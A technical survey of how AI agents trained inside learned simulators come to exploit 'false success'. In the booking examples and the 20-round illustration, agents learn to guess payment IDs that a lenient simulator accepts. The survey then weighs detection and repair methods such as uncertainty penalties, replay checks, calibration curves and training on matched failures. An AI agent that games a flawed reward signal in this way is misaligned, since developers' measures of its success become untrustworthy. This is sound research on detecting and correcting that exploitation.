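But an action can be rare in the data without looking unusual. A call with a guessed payment ID has the same tool name and fields as thousands of successful bookings. General language models have also been trained on so much text that few actions differ much from what is in it. The invalid command in Long and colleagues' ALFWorld example was the ordinary English word "put".

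Whether disagreement could help probably depends on where the sign of trouble lies:

| Invalid action | Where the sign of trouble lies | Could disagreement reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or malformed argument | In the call | Often, but a program can check this directly |
| Guessed payment ID | In the history, which contains no lookup | Perhaps, if some simulators notice the missing lookup |
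| Cancelled flight that the agent never looked up | In a database that the simulator can't see | No |

The last row shows a limit of every penalty of this kind. If the prompt is the same for a running flight and a cancelled one, the predictions are the same too, so any penalty calculated from the prompt and predictions subtracts the same amount from the true success as from the false one.

An equal deduction could still train the agent to check first. Suppose a simulator gives a booking a 90% chance of success if the agent hasn't looked up the flight, and 99% after a lookup shows it is available. Under a MOPO-style penalty, the blind booking is worth 0.60 and the checked booking 0.89. The gap grows from 0.09 to 0.29, which strengthens the agent's incentive to do the lookup. This works only if the simulator's probabilities reflect whether the flight's availability is known. A penalty for disagreement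 between simulators wouldn't have this effect if they all agreed on 90%. Neither would a penalty estimated from repeated runs at temperature 0, because the simulator would confirm the booking every time.

Hidden facts also lead to optimistic predictions in the board game Diplomacy, where all players move at once. According to *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026), plans made without knowing the other players' orders looked more successful when a language model simulated them than when the game engine replayed them, and considering more candidate moves increased the predicted gain but not the real one. The paper recommends accounting for uncertainty about the other players when comparing moves.

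### Limiting how the agent uses the simulator

Developers can also leave the reward unchanged and restrict where and for how long the agent relies on the simulator. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this for robots that follow written instructions. The robot's control model trains with GRPO inside a video simulator, which sometimes shows a grasp succeeding when the real one would fail.

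Besides a more stable simulator, WoVR relies on two measures. First, some simulated episodes start shortly before the grasp, often from a situation in which the robot has previously failed, so the simulator has fewer steps in which to drift. Second, after an initial stage of training, the developers run the improved robot in the real environment and train the simulator further on recordings of what happens.

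The researchers tested WoVR on LIBERO, a set of robot tasks in a physics simulator that serves as the real environment. Every method could use 2,500 real episodes per group of tasks. WoVR used 1,500 to train its first simulator and 1,000 to update it. The starting model had learned from a single demonstration per task.

| Training | Average success | Success on long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the demonstrations | 40.5% | 13.8% |
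| GRPO in the real environment | 44.6% | 14.6% |
| WMPO, another video simulator | 50.9% | 13.8% |
| WoVR | 69.5% | 35.8% |

The gain on long tasks is consistent with shorter simulated episodes preventing errors from building up, but the comparison with WMPO doesn't prove this, since WoVR also has a better video simulator. Jiang and colleagues measured success, not the share of simulated successes that were false.

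For the airline agent, starting close to the decisive moment would mean loading a real record of the conversation from just before the booking, with the real flight and profile already in the history. This is similar to the WebShop simulation that started from real search results. Shortening the episode alone wouldn't help much, because the simulator can wrongly accept a guessed payment ID in a single step.

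Updating the simulator addresses the shared bias more directly than a penalty, which leaves the simulator's mistake in place. Once the agent has started to guess payment IDs, its real episodes will contain many "payment not found" errors, and the simulator can learn from them. Hansen and Wang also used their warning signal as a bonus instead of a penalty, to lead an agent toward uncertain situations and record them. Both methods need some access to the real environment, whereas a penalty in principle does not.

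### The missing test on language-model simulators

No one appears to have published an experiment that trains an agent in a language-model simulator with an uncertainty penalty and checks the effect on false success. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses a penalty of the same form as MOPO's but involves no simulator; it subtracts the penalty from a reward model's scores when choosing the best of several answers.

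Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* that pessimistic methods suit low-dimensional control and "do not extend to free-form text observations". That is probably too strong as a principle, since MOPO's formula needs only an error estimate, but it does point to a practical problem. Two simulators may invent different reservation numbers and still agree that the booking succeeded, so comparing their words would exaggerate the disagreement. A developer would first have to reduce each response to the facts that matter, such as whether the call succeeded.

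*Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* corrects its simulated rewards in another way. According to *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), it rescales the predicted scores at every training step with a curve fitted to real results. This can shrink exaggerated rewards, but because the curve never reverses the order of two scores, a false success that the simulator ranks above a true one can't end up below it.

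The deciding experiment could begin without training an agent. It would need an environment that runs on code, such as τ-bench or the tool environments that Liu and colleagues used for EnvSimBench, so that the real result of every call is known. Several simulators would answer the same calls without seeing the database. Researchers would then take the calls that the simulators accept and compare the uncertainty penalty for those that the real environment rejects with the penalty for those that it also accepts.

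The natural measure is again an AUROC, here the probability that a falsely accepted call gets a larger penalty than a correctly accepted one. The penalty is useless against leniency at 0.5 and harmful below that, as in the example of the guessed ID and the travel certificate. With 200 calls of each kind, chance would move the result by about 0.03. If the simulators falsely accept one invalid call in ten, finding 200 such cases takes about 2,000 invalid calls, which is a hundred times the number of failing calls in EnvSimBench's main test.

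The calls being compared would have to be otherwise similar, or the penalty might only distinguish easy tools from hard ones. The test should also report results separately for malformed calls, calls with a warning sign in the history, and calls that fail because of hidden facts. One could repeat the test with one model sampled several times, with several fine-tuned copies, and with models from different developers to see how much of the bias is shared. Giving the same simulators the database would show how much of the bias comes from missing state.

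A good result would not show whether the penalty works during training, because an agent that learns to avoid penalised actions may settle on the false successes that every simulator accepts. The second stage would therefore train agents from the same starting point with several values of $\lambda$, including zero, and replay their simulated successes at regular intervals. The AUROC has to stay high as the agent changes. Real success also has to rise, because a large enough penalty can reduce false successes just by discouraging the agent from booking anything.

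## Whether checks against real data catch false success

An uncertainty penalty compares a simulator's predictions with one another, so it can miss a mistake that they all share. Comparing the predictions with real results can expose such a mistake, but each method of comparison misses certain mistakes.

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on recordings held back from training | Wrong responses to actions that are common in the logs | Leniency toward invalid actions that are rare or absent in the logs |
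| Replay of simulated successes | False successes that the agent produces now | Valid actions that the simulator rejects, and missing practice with errors |
| Real observations inside the simulation | Invented facts, such as products that don't exist | Wrong outcomes of later actions |
| Simulated rewards corrected with real outcomes | Rewards that are too high overall, and sometimes a specific shortcut | Shortcuts that no real run includes |

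### Accuracy on recorded steps

Suppose 2% of the actions in a developer's logs are invalid. A simulator that accepts every action, and makes no other mistakes, is right on 98% of the recorded steps, although its false-acceptance rate is 100%. A second simulator rejects every invalid action but also wrongly rejects 3% of the valid ones, so its accuracy is 97.1%. A developer who chooses by accuracy would therefore pick the first simulator, even though the second is better at catching invalid actions.

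Failing actions therefore need their own test set. A sample of 1,000 logged steps would contain only about 20. If the simulator accepts 10% of invalid actions, an estimate from 20 cases has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. With 500 cases it falls to 1.3 points, but finding that many in these logs would take 25,000 steps. It is much easier to produce invalid calls on purpose in an executable copy of the environment.

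A simulator can also predict single steps accurately and still produce many false successes. *From Word to World* (Li et al.) reports that a simulator based on Qwen2.5-7B predicted 98.6% of single SciWorld steps exactly, yet at least 27% of GPT-4-turbo's simulated successes in SciWorld were false. This may be partly because errors accumulate over an episode. If they were independent, about a third of 30-step episodes would contain at least one. GPT-4-turbo may also have taken actions that were rare in the recordings of GPT-4o's behaviour from which the simulator had learned.

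Logs have a more basic limitation, because they usually show only one action in each situation. *World Models Dream of Success* includes a short proof of why this matters. Suppose the logged agent's action is always determined by the situation $x$, so that $a = \pi(x)$. Then for any simulator $f(x, a)$ there is another one,

$$h(x) = f(x, \pi(x)),$$

that ignores the action and fits the recordings equally well. If every logged agent looked up the payment ID before booking, a simulator could learn that bookings succeed at this point without ever reading the ID. More logs from the same agents wouldn't reveal the problem. (The proof shows that such a simulator would fit the data, not that training actually produces one.)

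A test can expose a simulator that ignores the action by pairing two actions in the same situation, one that works and one that fails. The simulator gives both actions the same verdict, so it gets exactly half of the verdicts right.

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, prove that when an agent chooses between candidate machine-learning programs, a simulator trained to make recorded outcomes as probable as possible can still rank the worse program higher every time. This is plausible because such training rewards accuracy on every detail of an outcome, while the choice may depend on just one. Their alternative, ForeCritic, is trained directly to predict which of two programs does better, using about 5,000 pairs of executed programs. With ForeCritic, three existing research agents finished tasks 4.4 to 7.5 times faster on average, and their mean scores either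 rose or stayed within 0.01 of the original.

### Replaying simulated successes

Replay tests the actions that the agent actually takes, including ones that no logged agent tried. If a share $q$ of simulated successes is false, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen replays include at least one failure is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n.$$

If 5% of the successes are false, a developer who replays 59 of them has a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. For the same chance, the developer needs 14 replays if 20% are false and 299 if 1% are false. If all 59 replays succeed, the developer can be 95% confident that the false-success rate is below about 5%.

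Seeing one failure doesn't show how common failures are. If the true rate is 20%, an estimate from 59 replays has a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

The sample must come from the agent as it is now. In the earlier example of training over 20 rounds, an agent gradually switches to guessing payment IDs while the simulator stays the same. The false-success rate changes as follows:

| Round | False-success rate | Replays needed for a 95% chance of seeing a failure |
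|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 118 |
| 5 | 10% | 28 |
| 10 | 33% | 8 |
| 20 | 86% | 2 |

A developer who replays 200 successes before training would find about five false ones and might reasonably accept that rate. By round 20, this result is almost useless for judging the agent, and two fresh replays would probably be more informative than the original 200.

*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* measured this kind of drift in a real training run. The agent, Qwen3.8-27B, proposes changes to how small language models are built and trained. Testing a proposal means training a model, so GPT-6-sol predicts the improvement instead, with the results of 100 real experiments in its prompt. When those records stayed fixed, GPT-6-sol ranked 72% of proposal pairs correctly after 16 training steps but only 37% after 128, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. The agent's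 proposals had changed during training, while GPT-6-sol had stayed the same.

Replay also requires an environment that the developer can reset. Replaying a booking on an airline's live site would buy a ticket.

### Real observations inside the simulation

Developers can also give the simulator real facts while an episode is running. For example, Li and colleagues started WebShop episodes from real search results instead of invented ones, which raised GPT-4o's consistency ratio from 56% to nearly 100%.

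This is strong evidence that real observations make simulated actions work better in the real store, but weaker evidence about false success. Without the real search results, GPT-4o succeeded in 17.4% of simulated episodes and 16.5% of replays, compared with 29.4% of direct attempts. These figures imply that at least 5% of the simulated successes were false, so the false-success rate may have been low even without real results. The ratio of replay success to direct success was poor mainly because GPT-4o rarely succeeded in the simulation, perhaps because the invented results didn't include the right product.

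The problem was worse for GPT-4o-mini, which succeeded 4.9% of the time in simulation and 1.0% on replay. At least 80% of its simulated successes were false, although those two success rates probably correspond to only five simulated successes and one successful replay.

Real observations can remove errors that come from missing facts. If a real flight search shows that the airline has cancelled the Chicago flight, the simulator has enough information to reject the booking. But it could still ignore the cancellation, or follow an instruction to let doubtful calls succeed. And if the agent guesses a payment ID without looking up the customer's profile, the simulator can't check the guess unless the developer supplies the profile.

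Real data can also contradict the simulation. Suppose the agent books the last seat on a flight in the simulator. A new query to the real database would still show the seat as free, because the booking exists only in the simulated history. The developer would have to combine the real data with a record of the simulated changes.

#### Checking one step before taking it

An agent can avoid most of this problem by acting in the real environment and simulating only its next step. Li and colleagues tried this in WebShop, where a purchase ends the episode and can't be undone. Before buying, the agent used the simulator to predict whether the purchase would succeed. If the simulator predicted failure, the agent kept shopping.

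All seven agents did better with this check. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29.4% to 36.7% when it could check up to 50 times per task. But allowing more checks didn't always help. GPT-4-turbo's rate rose from 17.7% to 33.3% with up to two checks, but only to 25.6% with up to 50.

Li and colleagues suggest that repeated checks change the agent's context and therefore its behaviour. Leniency could also contribute. If the simulator has an independent 10% chance of wrongly approving each bad purchase, an agent that tries two bad purchases has a 19% chance of getting at least one approved, and an agent that tries ten has a 65% chance.

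### One curve for all rewards

In *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, a method called WMRL uses real outcomes to correct the scores that a model predicts for agents' competition programs. The model checks each program separately for eight kinds of problem, such as a missing file or an invalid submission.

Leniency is part of the design. The prompt instructs the model to "DEFAULT TO PASS" and describes a false alarm on working code as worse than a missed error. The stated reason is that most real submissions run without trouble.

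WMRL also runs about 10% of the groups of attempts for real. This produces pairs of predicted scores $\hat r_j$ and real scores $r_j$, to which it fits a curve:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_{f\ \text{non-decreasing}} \sum_j \big(f(\hat r_j) - r_j\big)^2.$$

WMRL first fits the curve after 200 pairs and refits it after every 64 new ones. At each training step, the latest curve converts the predicted scores into corrected rewards.

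Because the curve never falls, it can't put a false success below an honest one that the simulator scored lower:

$$\hat r_{\text{false}} > \hat r_{\text{honest}} \;\Rightarrow\; \hat f(\hat r_{\text{false}}) \ge \hat f(\hat r_{\text{honest}}).$$

Subtracting the group's average from both rewards leaves their order unchanged, so the false success still gets at least as much credit. Here is an example with equal numbers of each kind of attempt:

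| Attempt | Simulated score | Average real score | Score after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessed payment ID | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Careful booking | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Failure that the simulator recognises | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The curve cannot fall, but the real scores do, so the best fit gives both kinds of booking the average of their real scores. This removes the guess's advantage but gives the agent no reason to prefer the careful route.

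The paper proves that the simulator's bias fades as real results accumulate, but the proof assumes that the bias never reverses the order of two true scores, which rules out this kind of false success. A developer could fit separate curves for bookings with and without a profile lookup, which could reverse the order, but would first have to suspect that the lookup matters.

WMRL also trains the agent directly on the real scores, which gives it another defence. In the booking example, guessing succeeds 21 percentage points more often than the careful route in simulation and 55 points less often in reality. Real results therefore need roughly $0.21/0.76 \approx 28\%$ of the total weight or more for training to favour the careful route. Ten percent of the groups at normal weight isn't enough, but WMRL can count them up to four times, which raises their share to 31%, just above the threshold.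 The curve also helps by reducing the simulated reward for guessing.

The method worked well in the competitions. The table shows the average leaderboard percentile of agents with 4 and 9 billion parameters on new competitions.

| Training rewards | 4B agent | 9B agent |
|---|---|---|
| Real results only | 15.2 | 18.8 |
| Real and simulated, uncorrected | 13.5 | 16.8 |
| With extra weight on real results | 14.9 | 18.0 |
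| With the curve | 15.7 | 19.4 |
| With both | 16.4 | 21.6 |

WMRL also needed less than a third as much computing time as training on real results alone. The curve contributed more than the extra weight, which suggests that a curve can fix much of the simulator's bias. That is plausible for percentile scores, which can be somewhat too high and still in the right order. A curve can correct much less when the outcome is a booking that either succeeds or fails.

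### Running the proposals that the simulator likes best

The LM2LM method in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* doesn't have this limitation. It runs some of the agent's current proposals for real, mainly those with the highest predicted gains, and adds the results to the simulator's prompt. The simulator can then lower its prediction for one kind of proposal without lowering the others.

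Training pushes the agent toward highly rated proposals, so a proposal that the simulator wrongly rates highly does the most damage. In one case, the agent proposed changing how much text a small model called NanoChat processes before each update. The simulator predicted a normalised gain of 0.7 to 1.25, but the real gain was about −1.46. LM2LM ran seven such proposals in its first round of checks, and five made NanoChat worse. The simulator's prediction then dropped to −1.66. The proposal's share of the agent's NanoChat suggestions fell from a peak of 45% to 8% by step 64. Without any checks, the share reached 79%.

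LM2LM ran 100 proposals in three rounds, in addition to the 100 original experiments. For comparison, the researchers used the same number of runs in two other ways. The gains below are for new tasks and are given in thousandths of a bit per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

| How the extra 100 runs were used | Average real gain |
|---|---|
| Top-rated proposals, in three rounds during training | 17.06 |
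| Random proposals from the agent, in three rounds during training | 10.84 |
| Random additional experiments before training | 14.76 |

Random checks during training missed the NanoChat mistake in the first round, so the simulator didn't lower its prediction until the second. The agent took time to adjust, and the proposal's share of its suggestions peaked at 80% shortly afterwards. The checks also introduced a new mistake. A change to another model, OLMo, happened to work well in one real run, and the simulator generalised too much from that result and began to recommend the change widely. On new OLMo tasks, the change made up 53% of the agent's proposals by the end and, on average, made the models worse.

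With regular checks of top-rated proposals, the simulator ordered between 61% and 69% of pairs correctly throughout training. The new records raised its accuracy. When the simulator rated the same proposals at step 96 with only the original records, it ordered 46% of pairs correctly instead of 61%.

This approach helps correct a simulator but gives a poor estimate of its false-success rate, because the most highly rated proposals aren't a random sample. It also seldom reveals that the simulator has underrated a good proposal, because such a proposal rarely gets a real run. If every simulated success earns a booking agent a reward of 1, the ratings can't be used to choose which successes to check. A developer could instead check the kinds of action that become more common during training, such as the guessed payment IDs in the 20-round example.

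### Training on verified failures

Developers can also retrain the simulator on real results. The most informative experiments on how to choose those results come from robotics. *World Models Dream of Success*, published in October 2026, introduces CureWM, a method for repairing robot simulators that predict success too often.

CureWM starts from a recording in which a robot succeeds. It leaves the early actions unchanged and alters the later ones at several levels of severity, for example by weakening the grip or releasing the object too soon. It then runs every altered version in a physics simulator or on a real robot. Some fail and some still succeed, and CureWM adds both kinds to the training data with their true outcomes.

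In the main experiment, this produced 242 failures and 580 successes. The model being repaired estimates a value for each sequence of actions, and a value above 0.5 counts as a prediction of success. The researchers tested it on 484 new altered sequences that had really failed. "Optimism" is the share of these sequences that the model predicted would succeed. The value gap is the average value of successful actions minus that of failing ones.

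| Added training data | Training steps | Optimism | Value of failing actions | Value of successful actions | Value gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,500 | 79.3% | 0.594 | 0.597 | 0.003 |
| Fresh failures by the robot | 7,500 | 66.9% | 0.545 | 0.559 | 0.014 |
| Failures from altered recordings | 7,500 | 46.9% | 0.463 | 0.587 | 0.124 |
| Altered recordings, all labelled failures | 17,500 | 57.9% | – | – | 0.103 |
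| CureWM | 17,500 | 30.2% | 0.300 | 0.582 | 0.282 |

The researchers collected the fresh failures by letting the robot attempt tasks 8,000 times, which produced 238 failures. They then compared training on 140 of these with training on 140 failures from altered recordings. Both sets had the same number of failures from each task and were used with the same successful examples.

Fresh failures reduced optimism by 12.4 percentage points, but the model lowered its values for good and bad actions alike, so it was hardly better at distinguishing them. The failures from altered recordings lowered the value of bad actions far more than the value of good ones. One likely reason is that these failures share their opening actions with a success, so the model has to learn which later action led to the failure. None of the fresh failures began with exactly the same action as a success.

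The comparison somewhat favours CureWM because the test failures came from the same kinds of alteration as its training data. The two sets of failures also differed in type and timing. The paper therefore doesn't conclude that fresh failures are useless in general.

The model trained with every altered recording labelled a failure had lower optimism than CureWM on the failures used in training (10.3% against 16.9%). But it did worse on new cases, where its value gap was little more than a third of CureWM's. A developer who looked only at optimism on the training failures would have chosen the worse model.

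The same problem appears in another set of tasks, LIBERO-10. The repaired model predicted success for only 2.5% of the failures, but only because it predicted failure for almost every attempt, including 99.4% of the successes. Even in the main experiment, where CureWM clearly helped, the share of successes wrongly predicted to fail rose from 31% to 38%.

The size of the improvement varied between training runs. Four versions of CureWM had optimism between 30% and 43%. In two tests on a real robot arm, success-like predictions for failing actions fell from 27 of 30 to 10 of 30.

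#### Better prediction and better control

CureWM improved predictions, but the experiments don't show that it improved the robots' performance. The repaired model completed 96.6% of the LIBERO tasks, and the comparison model completed 96.8%. On a different benchmark, the version with the largest value gap opened a drawer in 17 of 30 attempts, down from 28 before the repair. Using the predicted values to choose among several actions also brought no statistically clear benefit.

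Part of this damage may be specific to robots, because in these models the same network predicts outcomes and chooses actions. Training it on failed sequences can therefore also teach it to perform them. When the researchers stopped the model from learning the failed actions themselves, success on a second task recovered from 23 out of 30 to all 30, although success on the drawer task rose only to 20. A language-model simulator is usually separate from the agent, so training it on invalid calls wouldn't directly teach the agent to make them.

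In *WorldGuide*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did find better control. They trained a predictor on successful and failed robot episodes, with failures from deliberate disturbances and partly trained robots. They then paired each success with a failure from the same task that looked almost the same around the moment things went wrong, and trained the predictor to tell the two apart. They used the predictor to supply a reward for training the robot. The table shows success rates on two benchmarks.

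| Training of the predictor | RoboTwin | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| No predictor | 80.1% | 96.5% |
| Successes only | 82.4% | 97.5% |
| Successes and failures | 83.0% | 97.8% |
| Successes and failures, then matched pairs | 85.7% | 98.4% |

Adding failures helped a little, and matching them with successes helped more, but only if the matches were good. When successes were matched with random failures from the same task, RoboTwin success fell to 78.3%, below the result without a predictor, perhaps because the model learned irrelevant differences in the scene.

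The choice of reward also mattered. Ordinary rewards based on similarity to the goal or on prediction error distinguished success from failure no better than chance, even with a predictor trained on failures. The reward that Liu and colleagues designed for the matched pairs had an AUROC of 0.85. On a real robot, the improvement was small in absolute terms, from 7 to 11 successes in 60 attempts.

### Matched pairs for tools

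The principle should carry over to software, where verified failures are much easier to produce. A developer could take a successful booking from τ-bench, restore the database to the moment before the call, and run several variations. One could use a guessed payment ID, and another could use a different valid card. If only one seat is left, a booking for one passenger succeeds but a booking for two fails. The code returns the true response to each variation, and the simulator trains on all of these responses.

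Developers need to run each variation rather than assume it fails. The second valid card, for example, changes the call but not the outcome. If a developer labelled every altered call a failure, the simulator would learn to reject valid payments, much as the robot model lowered its estimates for successful actions.

Guo and colleagues' results with MirrorAPI suggest that training on failing calls helps a text simulator reject other failing calls. But the evidence that matched pairs work better than unmatched failures comes from robotics, and even there the benefit didn't extend to every kind of error. When one type of alteration was left out of CureWM's training, the model sometimes improved on that type and sometimes got worse. Training a simulator to reject guessed payment IDs may likewise do little to stop it from letting an agent cancel another customer's reservation. A good test would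 leave whole categories of invalid calls out of training, not just individual examples.

Hidden facts also limit what paired examples can teach the simulator. Suppose two training examples contain the same history and the same booking call, but in one the airline has cancelled the flight. The inputs are identical and the results are opposite, so the simulator can do no better than predict a 50% chance of success for both. If 95% of flights run, training on equal numbers of each example would make the simulator far too strict. The pair can teach it to tell the two bookings apart only if the prompt includes the flight's status.
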